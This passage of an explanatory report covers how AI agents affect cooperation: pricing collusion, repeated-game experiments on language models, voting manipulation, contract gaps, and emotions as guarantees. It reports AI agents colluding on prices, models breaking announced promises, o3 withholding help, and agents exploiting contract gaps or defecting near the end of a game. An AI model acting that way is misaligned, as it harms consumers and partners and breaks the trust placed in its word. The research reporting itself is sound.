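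The law is less clear when separate programs arrive at high prices on their own. British law, like American law, requires some kind of agreement or coordination before the CMA can punish anyone. However, the CMA can investigate a whole market and impose remedies without deciding whether the businesses reached an understanding. That power comes closest to the approach Posner wanted, although it lets the regulator change the market, not punish the businesses in it.

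Regulation has therefore gone furthest against shared software and shared data. Two American shops that use different agents, watch only each other's public prices and never communicate would probably break none of these laws, however high their prices rose. Checking the owners' intentions would not help either. A merchant might ask ChatGPT whether it would collude, as Fish and her co-authors did, and be told firmly that it wouldn't.

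The CMA suggests testing how agents respond to different instructions and adding an explicit rule against collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, such a rule made GPT-5-mini agents with equal data charge about 1.04, barely above their costs and far below the competitive price. A company that adopted the rule would lose most of its profit, so few would adopt it voluntarily. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the instructions reduced prices but did not remove the problem. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them even more.

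Lee's results also make it harder to decide whom to hold liable. A court that looked for the seller that first raised prices would often find the one that gained least from the collusion, while the seller that gained most might only have followed the increase, pricing a few cents lower.

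## Does calculating further make agents cooperate less?

Colleagues on a project with a fixed end date can help each other because nobody reasons backward from the last day, when help can no longer be returned. An AI agent could do that reasoning for them, but whether it would then stop helping depends on more than its ability to calculate.

### Ten rounds, counted backwards

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 20 each.

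When both players know which round is the last, cooperation can break down from that round backward. The table shows the reasoning behind this, called backward induction, step by step. It assumes that the partner cooperates until a planned round or until the player defects.

| Partner plans to defect from | Best reply: defect from | Earnings with the best reply | Earnings with the partner's own plan |
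|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Round 10 | 21 | 20 |
| Round 10 | Round 9 | 20 | 19 |
| Round 9 | Round 8 | 19 | 18 |
| Round 2 | Round 1 | 12 | 11 |

Each step gains one point for the player who takes it. After ten steps, both players defect from the start and earn only 10 points each. But they take all ten steps only if each expects the other to reason almost as far. A player who expects a partner to take two steps should take three, and still cooperate for the first seven rounds.

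### Why people cooperate anyway

One explanation is that people use strategies too simple to exploit the end of the game. Abraham Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that selfish players can cooperate in equilibrium if the complexity of their strategies is limited. He treats a strategy as a simple machine with internal states, as he explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move helps determine the next state.

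The rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever" needs two states. A machine that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs ten states to count the rounds. If both players are limited to nine states, a machine facing the two-state rule can first defect no later than round nine. If it defects then, it earns 2 in each of the first eight rounds, 3 in the ninth and 1 in the tenth, for a total of 20. Steady cooperation also earns 20, so the machine gains nothing by defecting.

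Neyman later showed in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that players can cooperate even when the limit on their memory states is far higher than the number of rounds. They can follow a pattern of moves so intricate that remembering it uses up the states they would need to count the rounds. An AI agent, however, can easily count to ten, and software can tell it which round it is in.

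Another explanation works even for players who calculate perfectly. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that a little uncertainty about the other player can be enough. Suppose a partner is loyal with probability p, meaning that they never defect first, even in the last round. Otherwise, the partner defects from the start. Over n rounds, a player could defect throughout, or cooperate once, continue only if the partner also cooperated, and defect in the last round. The expected earnings are

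defect throughout: p(n + 2) + (1 − p)n
cooperate first: p(2n + 1) + (1 − p)(n − 1).

Cooperating first is at least as good as defecting first when the chance that the partner is loyal is at least one divided by the number of rounds. A 10% chance is enough in a ten-round game, and a 1% chance is enough in a 100-round game. A selfish partner can work this out too, and so has a reason to act loyal until near the end. The argument still holds when players calculate better, but it fails if they are certain that their partner is selfish.

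People do learn to defect sooner. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combined data from earlier experiments with data from a new one. The payoffs and the number of rounds affected how often people cooperated at first, although by backward induction neither should matter. With experience, subjects settled on plans like those in the table, cooperating up to a certain round and then defecting. That round came earlier as they played more games.

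A 2017 experiment by Andrew Mao and three co-authors ran long enough to show that the shift toward earlier defection can stop. Over 20 weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then settled. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating with cooperative partners to the end, although this cost them money. Cooperation in games with a known end therefore seems to depend on players like these as well as on players who don't think far ahead.

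### Is intuition more generous than thought?

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they stop to think. In their experiments, people who decided quickly gave more to a common pot than people who took longer, and people under time pressure gave more than those who had to wait. If this were generally true, the effort of thinking would protect cooperation by discouraging people from stopping to think.

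A 2017 replication by 21 laboratories did not confirm that time pressure makes people give more. Across everyone assigned to the two conditions, those under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. The original pattern reappeared only when the researchers excluded people who had missed their time limit, including about two-thirds of those under pressure. People who can decide in time may be more cooperative to begin with, so that comparison can't show that time pressure increases giving.

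### Early tests of reasoning models

Many language models can now reason in writing before they answer, so the same idea is easy to test on them. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a public goods game played once. Four players each had 100 points to keep or put into a pot, which was doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and in 33% when it had to reason in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

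They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials of a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | Same model, extended thinking: 96 |

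Cooperation fell sharply in the OpenAI and Google rows, but those rows compare different models. Only Anthropic's row compares a model with itself, and there the drop was only four points. DeepSeek's V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning. Defecting is also the correct choice for a player who cares only about scoring points and will never meet the partner again. The instructions did not say what the models should care about, so a model that defected did not miscalculate, though it may have misjudged what people wanted from it.

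In a harder test, Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public goods game repeatedly, for ten rounds, without saying how long it would last. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating, while groups of o1 cooperated only about 20% of the time and earned much less. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o then contributed less too, and cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. A calculating member can therefore earn more than the others while reducing what the group earns as a whole.

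*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it. Agents could also choose a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) |
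|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. At the high setting, which was run only once and gave unstable results, agents spent so much on punishment that they earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

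### What newer models do

Both experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later results do not fit a simple rule that reasoning makes models selfish. When Tewolde and colleagues told newer models to maximise their own points, the models defected in one-off games with or without reasoning. Turning off written reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment often made cooperation erratic from one run to the next.

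*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the widest comparison, of 25 models on 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39–40% of the time whether or not its thinking mode was on. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Across all the models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, though their scores for strategic reasoning were fairly similar. Differences in training seem to affect cooperation more than how far a model can calculate.

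Affonso's games usually had ten rounds, and the models knew this. Three patterns appeared.

- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than half the time up to round nine, but never in round ten.
- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round one and still did so 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games.

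The strongest models played each game only once against each opponent, and the opponents followed fixed rules, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found similar differences in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if it had heard that the generous partner was cooperative, which conflicts with its behaviour in Affonso's games. How a model treats a known end evidently depends on the setting as well as the model.

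Neither study shows cooperation unravelling all the way to the first round. GPT-5.2 played against a scripted partner that would not anticipate its last-round defection, so it had little reason to defect earlier. Two agents that know each other's habits would have more reason to. If a supplier's agent knows that the buyer's agent runs on a model that always defects in the last round, its best move according to the table is to defect one round before that. Published test results could therefore remove the doubt that, according to Kreps and his co-authors, keeps selfish players cooperating.

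Some models do not seem to reason backwards from the last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions fall over the rounds of such a game, but the models' stayed level or rose, even when the instructions pointed out the last round. They did contribute more when the game had no fixed end, and Teo concludes that they recognise the type of game without working through it. These are small models from 2024, so stronger ones may well reason backwards.

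### When thinking further favours cooperation

Players who calculate ahead will both defect in a ten-round game with a known end. In an open-ended game of the same average length, they will find that cheating a partner who punishes defection loses them far more than it gains. An agent that reasons well should therefore cooperate more in a lasting relationship than an agent that considers only the present round.

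Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found models that stop calculating too early. They tested small, freely downloadable models in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 5. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B often wrote out the calculation for a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, then

cooperate: 3p
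defect: 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1.

Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but that calculation omits how the choice affects the partner's later behaviour. When Qwen3-8B was reminded that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones widened from 53 to 80 percentage points, mainly because it cooperated more steadily with the generous ones. The same reminder didn't help a model without built-in reasoning.

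The newer models tested by de Melo and colleagues made this distinction without a reminder. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with one that tried to exploit them. In another game, where cooperating pays best whatever the other player does, older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying their partner or protecting themselves from a danger that did not exist. The newer models always cooperated. They still did better than the older models when the researchers reduced their thinking time, so part of the improvement probably came from training.

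People with stronger cognitive skills also seem to choose better strategies, cooperative or not. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against computer opponents. Cognitive ability predicted whether they played well or made mistakes, while other personal traits predicted a lasting tendency to cooperate.

Hiding the end of a game can be enough to keep cooperation from unravelling. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes games that always lasted 15 rounds, a length hidden from the models. The models cooperated about 90% of the time right up to the last round. By contrast, one agent quoted in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) was playing a game with a known length of three rounds. It noted that its partner had cooperated twice and had no rounds left to respond, then defected.

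Further thought can support cooperation even in a one-off game, if two agents are likely to think alike. As with two sellers who take advice from the same model, cooperating gives a higher average payoff if the agents' choices match more than three-quarters of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Some language models act on it anyway. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models by telling them how similar they were to the other player. Some switched to full cooperation above a certain level of similarity, and models followed the paper's formal predictions more closely when they reasoned more. But the effect varied greatly between models, and some cooperated less when told about differences instead of similarities.

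An agent benefits from all this only if it recognises what kind of situation it is in. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, while most of the models tested did not respond this way. More surprisingly, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 withheld help even though it would have lost nothing by helping. Leverage, negotiation and similar terms appeared 373 times in its private notes, although the task involved no market, so it seems to have mistaken teamwork for a negotiation.

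### Elections that are hard to manipulate

Some rules work partly because exploiting them takes a lot of work. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, unless a single voter decides everything, any voting rule with at least three possible winners sometimes lets a voter get a better result by voting dishonestly. Suppose 21 people rank three candidates. If no candidate has a majority, the one with the fewest first choices drops out, and those votes pass to the voters' next choice.

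| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B | C |
| 6 | B | A | C |
| 5 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, C drops out and B beats A by 11 votes to 10. But if two of A's supporters put C first, B drops out instead, and A beats C by 14 to 7. The plan needs good information and coordination, because if five of A's supporters do this, A drops out and B wins.

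Ten candidates can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested in 1989 that the difficulty of finding a useful dishonest ballot could protect elections from manipulation. They described a voting rule for which this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case as the number of candidates grows. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the kind of elimination rule in the example.

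However, a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most others. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that, under fairly general conditions, no voting rule makes manipulation hard in most cases. In 2010 Toby Walsh tested the elimination rule by computer and almost always quickly found either a manipulation that worked or a proof that none existed. So ordinary programs had overcome most of this difficulty before language models could help.

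Voters in a large election don't know each other's ballots and can't easily coordinate, which helps protect the election from manipulation. A committee of 21 AI agents that have worked together for months may have neither protection, since each agent could predict the others' rankings from past votes. If supporters of every candidate manipulate the vote at once, they may elect someone most of them dislike.

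### Contracts kept in spirit

A contract can't cover everything, so the parties have to rely on each other to do some things it doesn't mention. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) summarises how the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry explain why even very valuable contracts contain vague phrases such as "best efforts". They compare the cost of writing precise terms with the cost of proving later what happened.

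Suppose a contract defines several levels of performance, and the drafters must distinguish each level from every other. Ten levels need 45 distinctions and eleven need 55, but the eleventh level helps only in the few cases that fall between two existing levels. The drafters therefore stop adding levels at some point, even if each distinction costs very little. The cost of proof doesn't have this effect in the model, because the parties pay only to establish what happened, not to describe everything that might happen.

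AI makes drafting cheaper, so contracts should become more detailed, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Suppose a contract distinguishes n levels, imprecise terms cost the parties $1 million divided by n², and drafting costs $100 for each pair of levels that must be told apart. The total cost is lowest with 12 levels. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $1 per pair, the best number rises only to 38, so a hundredfold fall in cost roughly triples the detail and still leaves gaps.

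Rinehart sees other obstacles. It may be impossible to compute every contingency, and an agent's logs may not satisfy a court as evidence. American states also forbid non-lawyers to draft legal documents for others. He suspects courts would reject a contract negotiated by two AI agents.

Agents also make the remaining gaps in contracts easier to find. Suppose a cleaning firm's contract lists 30 tasks, and its staff also do small jobs that aren't on the list, such as wiping the windowsills. These extras cost the firm $500 a month. Its manager has never compared the list with the work because that would take days, but an agent can do it in minutes. If the client would respond to losing the extras by cancelling future work worth $3,000 in profit, the firm should keep doing them. If it is the last month of the contract and neither side expects to work together again, the firm saves $500 by stopping.

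The client's agent could close this gap by adding the windowsills to the list, but a longer list may encourage the firm to treat anything still missing as optional. A promise to "keep the offices clean" gives a calculating agent less to exploit, because the client can object to a dusty windowsill even if nobody thought of windowsills when they signed. Precise wording is safer when the parties can foresee most of what matters. Otherwise, a broad standard is safer, as long as someone both sides trust can judge whether the firm has met it.

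There is much less evidence about contracts than about games. Experiments show some capable agents defecting when a game is about to end or when they won't meet their partner again. There seem to be no comparable tests of whether agents would exploit a gap in a contract with a regular partner, or leave it alone because the relationship is worth more.

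## Anger, guilt and loyalty as guarantees

Someone who always does what benefits them most at the moment has trouble making believable threats and promises, because others can work out when they will go back on them. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go. She promises not to go to the police, but once she is free, she will lose nothing by breaking her promise. He therefore dares not release her, although both would be better off if he could. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could report the other. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* points out that few victims have such a crime to confess.

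The victim would be safer if the kidnapper knew that she could not bring herself to break her word. Jack Hirshleifer discussed this kind of guarantee in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Others can believe promises from people who would feel too guilty to cheat, and threats from people who would be angry enough to punish even at a loss to themselves. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person known to blush has a great advantage when others need someone they can trust.

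### How anger makes a threat credible

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025, working draft) studies a game in which two players divide $20. The first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, he can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If he cares only about money, he will accept the $3. She foresees this and grabs.

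In their model, anger comes from disappointment. When the second player has to respond, he values an outcome at

his money − θ × his frustration × her money.

His frustration is the gap between what he expected and the most he can still get, and θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. If he expected her to share, he expected $13 and can now get only $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ to him, and punishing is worth 0. He punishes if θ is above 3/170, about 0.018, so even a slight temper is enough. If she knows this, she shares, and he never has to give up $3 to punish her.

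However, if he expected her to grab, he isn't disappointed and accepts the $3. The game therefore has two equilibria, and a threat can help the players reach the one he prefers. Once he has threatened to punish her and thinks she believes him, he expects $13 and will be angry if he doesn't get it.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 people, who played 20 rounds with changing partners and with punishment costing between $1 and $5. First players shared in 41% of games without messages and in 58% when the second player could write to them. In the basic version of the game, they shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When first players grabbed anyway, 43% of second players who had made a threat punished them, compared with 18% of those who had sent another message. Part of that difference may arise because people who already meant to punish were more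 likely to say so. People still considered the cost when they were angry. Without messages, second players punished 65% of the time when it cost $1 and 8% when it cost $5.

### Hard to fake and hard to switch off

An emotion works as a guarantee only if it is hard to switch off and hard to fake. If it were easy to switch off, the second player could calm down after the grab and take his $3. As Collins summarises Frank's reasoning in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, if people could easily copy the signs of an emotion, others would stop relying on them, and copying them would no longer bring any benefit.

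The signs don't have to be perfect. Suppose you earn 2 by dealing with an honest partner, 0 by dealing with a cheat and 1 by staying at home. Dealing with someone is worthwhile only if they are at least 50% likely to be honest. If 40% of people are honest and you can't tell which ones, you stay at home. But if 80% of honest people and 20% of cheats look sincere, then 73% of those who look sincere are honest, so dealing with them is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once more than about 53% of cheats look sincere.

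People may not read each other even that well. In a 2006 review of some 200 studies, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If 54% of honest people and 46% of cheats looked sincere, only 44% of sincere-looking people in the example would be honest, which is too few. Most of those studies involved strangers, and people may do better with friends and colleagues.

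Reed and DeScioli (2017) review their own experiments on facial expressions in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. In one, people talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This was true of both contrived and genuine smiles, though partners did not reliably respond to either.

Another experiment used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Proposers first saw a short video of the responder with a written demand. When she demanded 70% of the money, they offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. Her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%, which was believable anyway. Reed and DeScioli take this as evidence that anger makes doubtful threats credible. But the responder was an actress following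 instructions, so the experiment also shows that people believe faked anger.

### Paying to punish, and keeping promises

People pay to punish unfairness. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) draws its human figures for the ultimatum game from reviews of many experiments. On average, proposers offer 40% of the money and responders reject 16% of offers. Responders reject low offers much more often, turning down roughly half of those below a fifth of the sum.

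In a 2000 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Every token put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so someone who kept all 20 ended up 12 tokens better off than if they had contributed them all. When the groups changed every round, members contributed 19% of their tokens on average without punishment and 58% when they could pay to reduce each other's earnings.

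In a 2002 experiment with 240 students, no two people met more than once, so nobody who punished a free rider could benefit if that person contributed more later. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, so the rest of the group had to spend only a little over four tokens in total to make free riding unprofitable. Over six rounds, 84% of the students punished someone at least once. About three-quarters of the punishments were by people who had contributed more than average against people who had contributed less. Most students said they would feel strong anger towards a free rider.

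Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested promises in 2006. The first player could end the game with $5 each or trust the second player, who could then take $14 and leave nothing, or take $10 and give the first player $10 on average. When second players could send a message beforehand, the share of first players who trusted them rose from 56% to 74%, and the share of second players who took only $10 rose from 44% to 67%. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt, which people feel when they let down someone who was counting on them. In a later experiment, Christoph Vanberg gave some players a new partner who had been promised something by somebody else. These players did little to honour that promise, although the partner was counting on it, so people may care more about keeping their own word than about disappointing others.

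*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) objects that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. With the payoffs used in this report, cheating a cooperative partner earns 3 instead of 2. If guilt about cheating feels as bad as losing more than 1, cooperating with that partner becomes the better choice, and the players are no longer really in a prisoner's dilemma. Each still has to expect the other to cooperate, because someone who meets a cheat does better by cheating too.

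Punishment does not always defend fairness. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter published results from 16 cities. In some, such as Athens and Muscat, people also spent a good deal on punishing those who had contributed more than the punishers themselves, and the option to punish did less to increase cooperation there. The rejection of low offers also varies between societies. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers in the ultimatum game offered only 26% on average, and responders hardly ever refused.

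Anger and guilt also differ in whom they help. A responder who would angrily reject a low offer gets a larger share of a fixed sum, so a proposer who can choose will look for a more easygoing responder. A person who would feel guilty about cheating is an attractive partner, and both sides gain from the deal.

### Helping without weighing the cost

Loyal friends often help without first asking how much trouble it will be. In 2015 Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak proposed a reason people value this so much. In their model, a helper can check how much trouble helping would be before deciding, and the partner can see whether the helper checked.

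Suppose a relationship is worth 10 to the helper. Betraying the partner ends it, but brings the helper 2 on nine occasions out of ten and 30 on the tenth. The average temptation is 4.8, so a helper who never checks its size before deciding does better by staying loyal. A helper who does check will stay loyal when the temptation is 2 and betray the partner when it is 30. If the partner gains 1 from each act of help and loses 20 from a betrayal, the partner loses an average of 1.1 per occasion by dealing with a helper who checks. The partner should therefore leave anyone who checks, even if that person has always helped so far.

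An AI agent can compare the value of loyalty with every other offer with almost no effort, and without anyone else necessarily noticing. A friend who hesitates before saying yes reveals that they may be weighing the alternatives, but an agent can weigh them and still reply at once. Its owner could withhold information about other offers until the agent commits, but partners would need a way to check that the owner had done so.

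### Promises and threats from language models

An AI agent can write a furious refusal or a warm assurance for a fraction of a cent. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they say they will. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six one-off games. Each model was told what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose privately what to do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

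The models' promise-breaking is less serious than it sounds. They departed from the announced action 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but 38% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. The researchers also told the models to maximise their payout. They chose the announcements for the models, and Vanberg's participants also did little to keep promises they hadn't made. Most of the models' explanations didn't mention breaking a promise, but the instructions asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may consider things it doesn't write down.

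A promise can be worthless even if the agent does not want to break it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise things they cannot do. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between conversations might assure a customer that it will remember a complaint.

Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) note in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions* that people who have broken a stranger's trust often win it back with a promise or an apology that costs them nothing. According to *From Apology to Action* (2026), earlier studies had not established whether language models cooperate after they apologise.

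Models punish unfairness, sometimes more readily than people. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, run on four models. Each participant watched someone divide 30 points with another person, and could pay up to 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models' punishment rose sharply as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and the price affected their decisions less.

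Such a rigid rule would make a good deterrent if others could count on it. But simply asking the participants to rate their feelings first made punishment more likely, and the effect was larger for three of the models than for people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly reports that inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject unfair offers more often in the ultimatum game. An owner could therefore increase a model's anger before a negotiation and reduce it afterwards.

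Models also differ in when they punish. In further tests by Li and Shirado, each model could give up some of its own payoff to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with it or with someone else. The table shows how often each model punished in 100 trials.

| Model | Player had let the model down | Player had let someone else down |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
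| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 100 |

GPT-4o almost always punished those who cheated others but rarely punished those who cheated it, so other players could cheat it fairly safely. The reasoning models mostly punished less, though DeepSeek-R1 was slightly stricter than V3 when others were cheated.

Punishment doesn't reliably make groups of models cooperate. Bin Tareaf gave small, freely downloadable models a game like Fehr and Gächter's, and the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Teo found no benefit from punishment in models of any size he tested. People often retaliate when punished, but Teo's models hardly reacted. The correlation between the punishment they received in one round and the punishment they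 gave in the next was close to zero. Even a credible threat of punishment is useless if the model doesn't respond to punishment.

Bin Tareaf also changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, consistently rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers in the two versions of the game, even when accepting earned it 10 points and rejecting would have earned it 40. These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so those may not make the same mistakes.

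### How people treat an agent that stands firm

People seem willing to let a machine enforce fairness. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US how socially appropriate various choices were. Participants found it more appropriate to reject an offer made by a language model on someone's behalf than one made by a person, and they found a rejection by a model no less appropriate than a rejection by a person. Stingy offers may therefore provoke more anger when they come from a company's agent than when they come from a manager, and an agent that refuses such an offer may not seem out of place. But participants were only judging these choices, and people may behave differently when their own money is at stake.

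People feel less guilt when they exploit a machine than when they exploit a person, so an agent takes a bigger risk than a person would when it trusts a stranger's conscience. Yasseri and colleagues mention experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they believed were machines. An agent may need such incentives where a person could rely on the other side's guilt.

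### Can trained character take the place of emotion?

An agent can offer a guarantee without having feelings if it has a disposition that holds even when it would gain by breaking it. Training can produce something like this. In Malenfant's experiment, Claude Fable 5 usually gave up its own reward to protect its team when the other agent followed a script. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half the time, even in the final round.

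Others can also learn an agent's character in ways that would be impossible with a person. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that models' behaviour in cooperation games predicts how well they work together on scientific tasks. Suppose a deal earns you 1 if your partner is loyal and loses you 99 if not, so you need a partner who cheats less than 1% of the time. If your partner is an agent, you can put it through the same temptation 300 times and wipe its memory after each attempt. If it stays loyal every time, you can be about 95% confident that it cheats less than 1% of the time in that situation.

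A small change in the situation may undo this. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the instructions listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points. Describing the players as self-interested ended cooperation in two other models that had always cooperated. Testers should therefore vary the wording and the size of the temptation, and try to keep the agent from recognising the test.

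The same openness to testing can hurt a negotiator. A buyer who has access to the seller's model can practise on copies of it until one accepts a very low price, then make that offer to the real agent. This does no harm to an agent with a firm and reasonable minimum, since the buyer only learns not to offer less, but an agent that gives in to a particular phrase will lose money to every buyer who finds it.

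Even a model with an excellent record offers no guarantee if its owner can change its instructions. In the $20 game, if an agent has threatened to punish and the other player grabs anyway, the agent's owner would gain $3 by overruling it. The other player knows this, so the threat deters her only if she thinks the owner can't or won't step in. A contract or a program that she can read might convince her of that.

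Trained character can therefore serve as a guarantee in place of anger or guilt, but others would have to verify which model and instructions are running, how that combination behaves when it could gain a lot from betrayal, and that nobody can alter or replace it before it has kept its word. People offer some of this assurance because they can't change their temper or conscience overnight. Someone who only exchanges messages with an agent usually can't confirm any of these things, and has to rely on the reputation of the company or person behind it.

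## Replacing lost limits with contracts, mediators and deliberate delay

An agent that nobody trusts may still be able to sign a contract that makes breaking its promises unprofitable. People who think designed rules can replace human limits put much of their hope in such arrangements. Contracts, mediators and shared programs could replace guilt or a known temper as guarantees of how someone will behave. Fees, caps and delays instead restore obstacles that AI has removed.

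### Contracts and mediators

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two players who cooperate earn 2 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If only one defects, each then earns 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each earns 1. Each player now earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does, getting 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. Any payment above 1 has this effect, as long as someone can enforce it.

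A mediator works without payments. It moves for players who delegate to it and cooperates only if everyone has delegated. Against a player who also delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against a player who doesn't delegate, the two earn the same, so a player who would otherwise defect loses nothing by delegating. A navigation app that spread its drivers over several roads to prevent jams would be a mediator of this kind, though the drivers would have to trust it not to favour some of them.

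### Programs that read each other

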